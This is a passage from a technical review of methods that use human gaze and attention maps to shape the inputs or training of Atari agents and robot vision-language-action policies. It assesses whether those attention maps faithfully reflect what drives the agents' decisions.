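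*ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024) collects human attention through mouse clicks. An annotator clicks on the parts of a few frames that matter for a robot task, and a network learns from these clicks to predict a saliency map for new frames. The paper then compares ways of giving the map to an agent that learns from reward. The table shows average success on four simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, with three training runs for each.

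| Agent's input | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Image only | 46% |
| Image multiplied by the human map | 36% |
| Image with the human map as an extra channel | 58% |
| Human map only | 5% |

The same map helped as an extra channel, but masking with it lowered the average success rate in all four tasks, though only slightly in one. Liang and colleagues suggest that masked images from different moments may look too similar for the network to tell apart. Their main method therefore passes both the image and the map to an encoder and masks nothing while the policy learns, so the agent may still use parts of the image that are dark in the map, as in AGIL. The benefit of an extra channel may also depend on the task. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues added gaze maps to Atari frames in this way, scores were on average 11.8 per cent lower than with plain imitation.

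### Learning a mask from recorded play

Krauss and Yairi tested a stricter design in work first released in 2025 and revised in March 2026. Their agent has no second channel and receives only what the mask lets through. They doubted that gaze was the best source for a mask, because it leaves out memory and covert attention, so they derived their main mask from people's actions. If a network can predict a player's next move from a small part of the scene, that part may well contain what the player relied on. As with SSINet, however, showing that a part is enough to predict a move does not prove that the player used it.

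The experiments used the Atari-HEAD recordings of six games: Enduro, Freeway, Ms. Pac-Man, Riverraid, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Training for each game began with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them. It turns four stacked frames into a grid of 21 × 21 cells with 32 numbers in each. A mask network receives the same four frames and gives each of the 441 cells a value between 0 and 1. An action predictor then predicts the player's recorded action from the masked features.

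During training, the action predictor also receives filler from another frame, chosen at random. For a cell with feature f and mask value m, and the same cell in the other frame with feature f′ and mask value m′, the blended feature is

b = m · f + √((1 − m)(1 − m′)) · f′

The factor 1 − m′ keeps out the parts of the other frame that its own mask marks as relevant. Otherwise the filler might add a second Pac-Man to the scene.

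This blending makes prediction harder at intermediate mask values. Suppose m′ is 0. When m is 1, the predictor receives only the current frame's feature, and when m is 0, it receives only the filler. When m is 0.5, it receives half of the current feature mixed with 71 per cent of the filler, and it cannot directly separate the two. Even when m is 0.9, the input includes 32 per cent of the filler. Training therefore pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. When Krauss and Yairi left out the blending, fewer values ended up near 0 or 1.

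A penalty controls how much the mask shows. For a target λ, it is, apart from a tiny constant in the denominator,

penalty = |average of m − λ| / λ

With λ at 0.05, the mask can show about 22 of the 441 cells. If its average value is 0.08, the penalty is 0.6. At first, the penalty also applies to masks that show less than the target, but this part fades out over the first 100 epochs. The mask network takes λ as an input, so researchers can make the mask narrower or wider without retraining the network.

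The mask network is separate from the action predictor, but the two train together and could develop a code like the blank corner in Pong. The separation therefore does not ensure that the masks show decision-relevant features, contrary to Krauss and Yairi's argument. Filler from real frames, as in Hide&Seek, makes such a code harder to develop but does not rule it out.

For comparison, the researchers trained masks in the same way on the play of MDQN agents. To make a gaze-based mask, they also trained a network of the same basic design to predict where people had recently been looking. The prediction combines several recent gaze positions, because people remember what they have just seen. A threshold turns this prediction into a mask of 0s and 1s.

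### How closely the masks follow gaze

To compare the play-derived masks with predicted gaze, Krauss and Yairi calculated

alignment = Σ mᵢ gᵢ / average of m

where gᵢ is the share of predicted gaze in cell i. If a mask shows 5 per cent of the cells and those cells contain 16.3 per cent of the gaze, its score is 0.163/0.05 = 3.26. A randomly placed mask would score 1.0 on average.

Masks from human play averaged 3.26 over the six games, and masks from agent play averaged 2.49. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.00031) and was largest in Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man. An earlier version of the study, which used five games and rounded the masks to 0 or 1, gave averages of 4.40 and 3.55. The average for human play was therefore higher in both versions, although the exact values changed.

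Because people often look near the character they control, a mask that always showed that character might score well above the chance level of 1.0 without reflecting any particular decision. The masks from human play were also smaller on average, which can raise the score. Suppose the most-viewed 5 per cent of cells contain 40 per cent of the gaze, and the next 5 per cent contain another 10 per cent. A mask that shows only the first group scores 8, while one that shows both groups scores 5, although each follows gaze as closely as a mask of its size can. Part of the gap between people and agents may therefore come from the difference in mask size.

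In some scenes, the play-derived masks differed from gaze in understandable ways. In Space Invaders, predicted gaze fell mainly on the aliens, while the mask from human play also showed the shields and emphasised the aliens directly above the player's cannon. In Riverraid, where the background keeps changing, the mask also showed scenery that has no effect on play. Krauss and Yairi suspect they had too few recordings of that game for the mask to capture what people attend to.

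### Reinforcement learning with four kinds of input

Krauss and Yairi then trained new agents to play the six games from reward, using an improved form of DQN. All the agents received features from the autoencoder, which the researchers froze, and differed only in the mask:

- no mask;
- the mask from human play, with values below 0.1 set to zero;
- the gaze-based mask;
- the inverted mask, which multiplies each cell by 1 − m and so mostly shows what the mask from human play hides.

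The masks from human play and gaze both let through an average of 16 per cent of the grid, or about 71 cells. The inverted mask let through 84 per cent. Each agent trained for 2.5 million steps of four frames, or 10 million frames, and the researchers repeated every run with three random seeds. They tested the agents for 50 games per seed, with 1 per cent of actions chosen at random.

To combine games with very different scores, they used a relative score:

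relative score = (agent − random play) / (unmasked agent − random play)

If random play scores 300, the unmasked agent 2,300 and the masked agent 2,500, the masked agent's relative score is 2,200/2,000 = 1.10. The unmasked agent's relative score is always 1. Krauss and Yairi plot the final scores for each game as bars and give numbers for the averages.

| Mask | Share of features shown | Average relative score |
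|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 |
| From human play | 16% | 1.10 |
| Inverted | 84% | 0.68 |
| From gaze | 16% | 0.52 |

The mask from human play did significantly better than the gaze mask (p = 0.0024) and the inverted mask (p = 0.0162). Its 10 per cent lead over no mask was not significant (p = 0.238). A single game could also account for that whole lead, since a relative score of 1.60 in one game and 1 in the other five would average 1.10.

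The comparison with unmasked agents also changed between training and the final test.

| Game | Mask from human play, during training | Mask from human play, final test |
|---|---|---|
| Enduro | Better than no mask | Not better |
| Freeway | Better | About the same |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Better | Better |
| Riverraid | Slightly worse | Better |
| Seaquest | Slightly worse | Not better |
| Space Invaders | About the same | Better |

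Ms. Pac-Man was the only game in which the masked agents led both times. Agents took more random actions during training, which may explain some of the changes, but with three seeds the differences could easily be noise. It is safer to conclude that agents did about as well with 16 per cent of the features as with all of them, provided the mask came from human play.

The unmasked agents may also be a weak baseline. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct images, so it may preserve a large patch of background better than a small bullet. An ordinary DQN adjusts its early layers to the game, so it might gain less from a mask, or lose more. These experiments do not test that, because the encoder stayed frozen for every agent.

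### Why the gaze masks did badly

The gaze-based mask follows human gaze more directly than the other masks, but it produced the weakest agents on average. It did poorly in every game, and worse than even the inverted mask in all but Seaquest. So matching human gaze more closely does not necessarily make a mask more useful.

A mask based on human attention may hide information the agent needs. In Space Invaders, a mask that shows only the aliens hides the cannon, so the agent has to aim and dodge without directly seeing its own position. A person looking at the aliens still has peripheral vision and memory, but the agent has only the four stacked frames, and the mask hides the same features in all four.

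New agents get into situations that people avoid, but that alone doesn't explain why the gaze mask failed. Both mask networks learned from the same recordings, so the mask from human play should be affected too. The threshold may have contributed, since a small shift in predicted gaze can make an object vanish from the agent's input. Krauss and Yairi note that gaze might work better as a soft mask or an extra channel. Liang and colleagues' robot tasks give some support to using an extra channel.

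In Riverraid, too, the mask's usefulness did not match its likeness to human attention. This was the game in which Krauss and Yairi were least confident that the mask captured human attention, but agents with that mask scored higher than all the others in the final test. A mask can help an agent by keeping most moving objects and removing clutter, even if a person would have attended to different things.

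The mask from human play might also have an unfair advantage. The network that produces it learned to support predictions of human moves, so the mask's shape may indicate which move a person would make. An agent could then imitate people by learning to copy that move. The inverted mask has almost the same outline, and agents that received it usually did worse, so the outline alone is evidently not enough, though it could still help in combination with the visible features. Training an agent on the mask values alone, as Liang and colleagues did with their human map, would show how much it can learn from the shape.

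### What the inverted mask controls for

Krauss and Yairi took the idea of an inverted mask from Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues' 2021 paper, *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues built an agent called Mask-Attention A3C, with separate soft masks for the policy and the value estimate, and compared scores after inverting the highlighted area. Krauss and Yairi instead trained their agent with the inverted mask from the beginning. Their result therefore shows how well a new agent can learn from the remaining features, but gives little evidence about which features an existing agent uses.

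The inverted mask leaves the agent more than five times as many features as the mask from human play, which makes its lower average score stronger evidence that the 16 per cent were well chosen. But the two masks differ in both how much the agent sees and which parts it sees. A better control would show 16 per cent of the cells in the wrong places, for example by using the mask from a different frame of the same game. If agents did badly with that mask, the location of the visible cells would have to be the reason.

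Inverting the mask may also leave traces of the features it appears to remove. Where the original value is 0.9, the inverted value is 0.1, so a faint copy of the feature remains. Krauss and Yairi describe setting low values to zero only for the mask from human play. Neighbouring cells may also reveal part of a hidden object.

The results varied greatly between games. In Seaquest, agents with the inverted mask learned almost nothing. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they did about as well as unmasked agents. The mask from human play often centres on the chicken, so the inverted mask would hide the chicken but leave a hole that moves with it, and the agent could find its own position from that hole. Freeway may also require few decisions, since Zhang and colleagues' plain network predicted 96.7 per cent of players' actions there. However, the gaze mask lowered scores in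 Freeway, so agents in that game still need some visual information.

### What an observer could learn from these masks

An agent that receives only masked features reveals more about what its actions depend on than AGIL does. An observer can rule out the hidden cells, which cover most of the screen, as a basis for the agent's current action, except where information about them leaks through the mask's shape or neighbouring cells.

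The visible cells are less informative about the agent. The mask depends on the frame and on what the mask network learned from human play, not on the agent's policy, so a skilled agent and an untrained one would have the same mask for the same frame. An observer who mistook the mask for the agent's own attention would conclude that every agent had the same human-like priorities, regardless of skill.

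Krauss and Yairi did not test observers, and neither did the experiments with AGIL and ViSaRL. As with VisionMask, researchers could ask people to predict what the agent would do if an object disappeared, then check their predictions. People might predict well for objects outside the mask, whose removal should usually change nothing, and much worse for objects inside it.

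## Training an agent's attention to match human annotations

Researchers can also leave an agent's input unmasked and use human attention in its training loss. People supply a map of what matters in an image, and training penalises the agent when a map inside its own network differs. The trained agent acts on the ordinary image, without gaze data. Its map should look sensible to people because it was trained to match theirs, but its decisions may not follow that map. Whether they do depends partly on where the map is in the network.

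### A loss for overlooking what people look at

Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, trained imitation agents this way on the 20 Atari-HEAD games. They reduce the output of the last convolutional layer to a single grid and apply softmax, so its values add up to 1. With g for the human gaze map and f for this grid, the loss is, apart from a tiny constant,

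loss = Σ g · log(g / f)

This is the KL divergence that Guo and colleagues used to compare trained agents with people. It mainly penalises the network for overlooking places where people looked. Saran and colleagues chose this measure because people also use information from places they are not looking at.

With 15 minutes of recorded play per game, adding the loss improved plain imitation in 19 of the 20 games, by 95 per cent on average. AGIL, which masks one of its two channels with predicted gaze, improved it by 10 per cent in the same comparison. A version of AGIL that received the original image in both channels also outperformed plain imitation, so part of AGIL's advantage came from its larger network.

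The gaze loss also made agents rely less on a misleading cue. When Saran and colleagues printed the previous action on the frames, average scores fell by 34.0 per cent with the loss and 47.8 per cent without it.

Later layers receive the original features rather than the grid f, so a network could satisfy the loss with some features and choose its actions with others. Saran and colleagues recognised that a grid that matched human gaze would only show that the layer had learned what the loss trained it to produce, so they also blurred parts of the image, as Greydanus and colleagues do. They tested a network that estimates rewards from recorded play. In Breakout, only the network trained with gaze responded to the ball. In Ms. Pac-Man, the gaze-trained network did not respond to one of the two areas where people looked.

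Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who apply a similar loss in GABRIL, point out that a network could match gaze perfectly by keeping all the information related to it, yet discard everything else it needs to choose an action. Misleading cues would not affect such an agent, but it would play badly.

### How Concept-PPO gets from patches to actions

In *Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), an agent called Concept-PPO computes its action from the map itself. It divides an Atari frame into patches, for example 336 patches of 10 × 10 pixels. Small filters first mix in only a few neighbouring pixels, so each patch's features remain fairly local.

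An attention layer then gives each patch a set of weights over all the patches, which sum to 1. A patch's mask value m is the average weight it receives from all the patches. For each patch, the layer mixes the contents of all the patches according to that patch's set of weights, then multiplies the result by the patch's mask value.

Next, the network compares each masked patch with a short list of named concepts, such as player, ball and opponent. This gives a weight α for every pair of patch and concept. The overlay shows these weights in colour, so a patch with a high weight for "ball" appears in the ball's colour. For N patches, the action probabilities are

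γ(c) = (1/N) Σₚ α(p, c)

probabilities = softmax( Σ꜀ γ(c) · β(c) )

Here γ(c) is the total for concept c, averaged over the frame, and β(c) lists the concept's score for each action. These scores are the same for every frame.

To train the map, people mark the important patches in a small set of frames and name the concept in each. A separate network, the attention guider, learns from these annotations and then labels every frame the agent meets. With m* and A* for the guider's mask and concept labels, and A for the agent's concept weights, the full loss is

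L = L_RL + ψ ( ‖m − m*‖² + λ ‖A − A*‖² )

L_RL is the ordinary PPO loss, and ψ and λ set the weight of the human labels. The last term counts only the unmasked patches.

The mask's values add up to 1 over the whole frame, but the guider's target is 1 at every important patch, so the mask can't match the target exactly if more than one patch matters. With ten important patches, the best possible mask has 0.1 at each. A viewer can therefore compare patches within a frame but should not read the values as absolute.

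A good argument for this design is that the frame can influence the choice of action only through the concept totals, so a loss that changes the concept weights also changes the policy. Concept-PPO passes on one number per named concept, whereas Mott and colleagues' agent passes on four vectors of 184 numbers each, with no assigned meanings. If the annotators leave out the score display and the mask learns to remove it, the agent cannot use the score to choose its moves.

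### What the two propositions guarantee

Ji and colleagues support their claim of faithfulness with two propositions. According to one, as a patch's mask value approaches 0, so does its weight for every concept. The published formulas do not give this result, because the concept weights come from a softmax and therefore add up to 1 for every patch. When the mask is 0, all concepts get the same score and so the same weight, which is 0.25 if there are four concepts.

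The proposition is still partly right, because the weights of a fully masked patch no longer depend on its content. But if 300 of the 336 patches are masked, together they add about 0.22 to each of the four totals that are supposed to explain the action. Patches with low but non-zero mask values can also pass on information. A patch with a mask value of 0.001, below the average of about 0.003, could supply a third of the content that the attention layer mixes into one other patch.

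The other proposition is that if γ(c), the total for concept c, falls while the other totals stay the same, the action probabilities should never move closer to those that c would produce alone. This would hold if the policy averaged the probabilities that each concept favours, but it can fail when the policy adds raw scores and then applies softmax, as Concept-PPO does.

Suppose the ball's score for "up" is 1 point higher than its score for "down", and the opponent's is 6 points higher. The ball alone would give "up" a probability of 73 per cent. With both totals at 0.5, "up" leads by 3.5 points and has a probability of 97.1 per cent. Lowering the ball's total to 0.1 reduces the lead to 3.1 points and the probability to 95.7 per cent, which is closer to the ball's 73 per cent.

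The formulas guarantee that the totals and the fixed scores determine the action probabilities exactly, but not that a viewer can see why the totals have those values. The averaging makes this a serious problem. If the weights matched the annotations perfectly, the ball's total would be about the same with the ball at the top of the screen as at the bottom, so the policy could detect the ball but would lack the information to choose between moving up and down.

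Yet Concept-PPO plays Pong almost perfectly. According to the published formulas, it can learn the ball's position only if the sizes of the weights vary with that position. The ball's patch might have a weight of 0.9 when the ball is high and 0.8 when it is low. The overlay would colour the ball in both cases, so the viewer would miss the difference that determines the agent's move. Replacing the weights with the guider's exact labels and letting the agent play would show how much it relies on such differences.

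### Scores on six games

Ji and colleagues compared Concept-PPO with an ordinary convolutional PPO agent after 5 million training steps. The table shows average scores over five test games.

| Game | PPO | Concept-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| Seaquest | 438 | 770 |
| Space Invaders | 1,040 | 1,232 |
| Enduro | 218 | 336 |
| Assault | 2,852 | 3,415 |
| BattleZone | 17,000 | 28,200 |

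The paper reports an average improvement of 20 per cent for the five games other than Pong, but the scores in its table imply about 47 per cent. Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement to the human guidance. However, the two agents also have different networks, and the comparison does not include Concept-PPO trained without the human labels. The scores therefore show that the design need not harm play, but they do not show that the annotations improved it.

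### The Concept-PPO user study

For the user study, Ji and colleagues recruited 30 people online and used three of the games: Pong, Space Invaders and BattleZone. Participants first chose the concepts they considered most important for playing each game. They then watched videos with four kinds of explanation and said what the agent seemed to be focusing on. The four kinds were Concept-PPO's explanations, gradient maps, the perturbation maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and the attention maps of Mott and colleagues, which Ji and colleagues copied from the Mott project's website.

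Agreement was measured as the overlap between the concepts that more than half of the participants considered important and the concepts that more than half saw in a map. The overlap is the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Concept-PPO scored 1 in Pong, 1 in Space Invaders and 0.67 in BattleZone. The overlap for two of the competing methods can also be calculated from the published percentages.

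| Game | Concept-PPO | Gradient map | Perturbation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Space Invaders | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| BattleZone | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

In Pong, the gradient map matched people's choices as well as Concept-PPO did, without any training on human annotations. The perturbation map matched them less well only because 67.9 per cent of participants saw it highlight the score display. If the agent did respond to the display, as the Amidar agents did, the map was penalised for correctly showing what the agent responded to.

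The 50 per cent cut-off also makes the scores sensitive to a few participants' answers. In Pong, 16 of the 28 participants (57.1 per cent) considered the opponent important. If two of them had left it out, the scores of Concept-PPO and the gradient map would both have fallen to 0.67.

In BattleZone, three-quarters of participants considered the cross hair important, but the annotators had not marked it as a concept, and only 20 per cent of participants saw Concept-PPO focusing on it. The method therefore aligns an agent's attention with the priorities of its annotators, which may differ from those of the people who later read the map.

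Concept-PPO's clearest success was in readability. On average, about 82 per cent of participants agreed that it had correctly coloured the concepts it was trained to recognise. A coloured label is more informative than an unlabelled bright patch, particularly in a busy scene.

More than 70 per cent of participants preferred Concept-PPO in Pong and Space Invaders, and more than 80 per cent did in BattleZone. But participants were asked for the best explanation, defined as one that focused on regions they agreed with and linked those regions to predefined concepts. The gradient and perturbation maps have no concept labels, and the DeepMind agent's heads were never trained on any. Participants also saw a list of Concept-PPO's intended concepts and colours before judging its maps.

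These results provide little evidence about faithfulness. The maps were trained to agree with people, so their agreement mainly shows that the training worked. An overlay taken directly from the attention guider would probably have done as well, even though the guider has no information about what the agent is doing. Some of the maps, at least those from DeepMind, also explained a different agent, which may have had different habits, so a less sensible-looking map could still have been more accurate.

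Nobody asked participants to predict what an agent would do, although earlier user studies of overlays included such questions. The version of Pong in which the opponent stands still would be a good test for Concept-PPO. The annotators marked both the ball and the opponent as important, so training allows the agent to follow either, and the overlay should colour both. Participants could predict, with and without the overlay, how well the agent would cope when the opponent stopped, and researchers could then run the game to check.

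### Gaze losses for robot policies

Two projects from the University of Hong Kong apply gaze losses to vision-language-action models. These are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Inside them, vectors called tokens represent patches of the image and pieces of the text. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, summarise the instruction in one query and match it against the image tokens, which gives an attention map S. With G for the gaze map on the same patches, the loss is

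L = L_action + λ Σⱼ Gⱼ log(Gⱼ / Sⱼ)

L_action trains the robot to copy recorded demonstrations. If half the attention falls where people look, in the same proportions as their gaze, the sum is log 2, or about 0.69. With λ at 0.001, the weighted sum adds only about 0.0007 to the loss.

Recordings of robots rarely include gaze, so Pani and Yang used a network to predict it. They trained the model π0 with and without the gaze loss and tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a bowl and placing it on a plate. With the loss, average success rose from 82.0 to 90.8 per cent. On a real robot, success rose from 32 to 44 per cent for placing a cube on a plate and from 64 to 72 per cent for putting a cup in a container.

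The attention maps also became more human-like. The ten patches with the most attention contained 19 per cent of the predicted gaze without the loss and 51 per cent with it. But success fell from 80 to 73.3 per cent on the task with a bowl in a cabinet drawer, and in one failure the agent attended to the cabinet handle instead of the bowl.

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used recorded gaze instead of predicted gaze. Twenty people operated a robot while watching its camera feeds on a screen, and an eye tracker recorded their gaze 300 times a second. The dataset contains 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks.

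An operator sees one camera view at a time, but the policy receives several, so the researchers calculate where each gaze point would fall in the other views. Across five tasks, this worked for 71.0 per cent of the targets in the right wrist camera and 79.4 per cent in the left. For the rest, they use a patch in the centre of the image, so a fair share of the targets in those views do not come from human gaze.

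The researchers trained the model π0.5 with and without the gaze loss and ran it 100 times on each of 18 real tasks. With the gaze loss, average success rose from 48.1 to 58.6 per cent, and every task improved. The largest gain was 25 percentage points, for placing a cup on a plate.

Half of the trials used familiar scenes, and the other half used scenes with moved objects, changed surroundings or added distractors. Success was 15.5 points lower in the changed scenes when the robot was trained without the gaze loss, and 16.5 points lower when it was trained with it. The gaze loss improved success on both kinds of trial but did not make the robot less sensitive to changes in the scene. One might have expected lower sensitivity if the robot had stopped relying on the background.

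On six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues also trained the attention towards other targets.

| Target for the attention map | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Equal weight everywhere | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Predicted gaze | 67.2% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |

Bad targets made the robot perform worse and good ones made it perform better. This is the best evidence that training the map changes the policy, because it would be hard to explain if the map had no connection to the actions. It also shows that the content of the gaze map matters, since otherwise any extra loss term would have helped.

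The gains may be smaller for stronger policies. In GazeAct's simulated test, success rose from 57.9 to 69.6 per cent on the LIBERO tasks that vary object positions. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.5 per cent on the same tasks for a version of π0.5 trained without gaze.

The robots succeeded less often when they were trained to imitate gaze more strictly. On the six real tasks, success fell from 73.5 per cent with λ at 0.001 to 58.0 per cent at 0.01 and 38.0 per cent at 10. Pani and Yang found the same pattern in simulation. They also tried blurring the parts of the image away from the predicted gaze, and success in one set of tasks fell from 85.9 to 78.5 per cent. This fits the poor results of gaze masks in Atari games, since blurring and masking remove information that a mild gaze loss leaves in the image.

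*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off for models trained to cite image locations as they reason about questions on images. Models that had to follow every human fixation cited locations closer to human gaze, but they were right 55.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for models whose training examples used gaze as a loose guide. After further training on correct answers alone, the loosely guided model and one that had never used gaze both reached 68.8 per cent, although the guided model remained more human-like.

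### Whether the attended regions drive the robot

Neither robot project hid the attended regions to see whether the robot's actions changed. Both present example maps as evidence of better visual grounding, and Pani and Yang say the maps increase trust. But the gaze loss acts on attention from the instruction to the image, while the part of the model that generates movements can also attend to the image directly.

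Shi and colleagues tested these routes in π0.5 and another model, OpenVLA, neither of which had gaze training. When they stopped π0.5's action generator from attending to the image, success on four sets of LIBERO tasks fell from at least 93.5 per cent to at most 4 per cent. When they blocked the generator's access to the text instead, success stayed above 96 per cent on three sets and fell to 39 per cent on the fourth, which has longer tasks.

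Movements in π0.5 depend heavily on a route that the gaze loss does not directly shape, though the loss can still affect them because both routes use the same image features. Blocking the exchange between image and text before action generation also hurt performance, so the instruction's attention may matter at that stage. But a map of that attention may differ from a map of what the movements depend on.

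Shi and colleagues also compared attention from the action generator with the effects of hiding objects. The most-attended patches overlapped with the robot and the target objects to a similar degree in both models, scoring 0.22 for π0.5 and 0.20 for OpenVLA, where 1 would be a perfect match. But π0.5's success rate fell most when the target object was hidden, by 76 percentage points, while OpenVLA's fell most when the robot was hidden, by 69. Models with similar attention scores can therefore rely on different objects. In LIBERO-VPro, hiding the object harmed most policies fairly little, so such results may also depend on how researchers hide it.

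Researchers could run the same test on GazeAct by hiding the most-attended patches, and separately an equal number of other patches, in policies trained with and without gaze. If the gaze loss made the robot's decisions depend more on the patches its attention map highlights, the extra drop in performance from hiding those patches instead of others should be larger for the policy trained with gaze.

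Another design applies gaze directly to the information the agent uses to choose its action. Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, convert Atari frames into statements such as "the enemy is close to the player", each with a probability, and multiply that probability by the share of predicted gaze on the objects involved. If the statement has a probability of 0.9 and the gaze factor is 0.6, the input to the rules for choosing an action is 0.54. This ensures that gaze affects the decision but makes the number harder to interpret, because 0.54 could mean that the enemy may not be close or that a person would probably be looking elsewhere.
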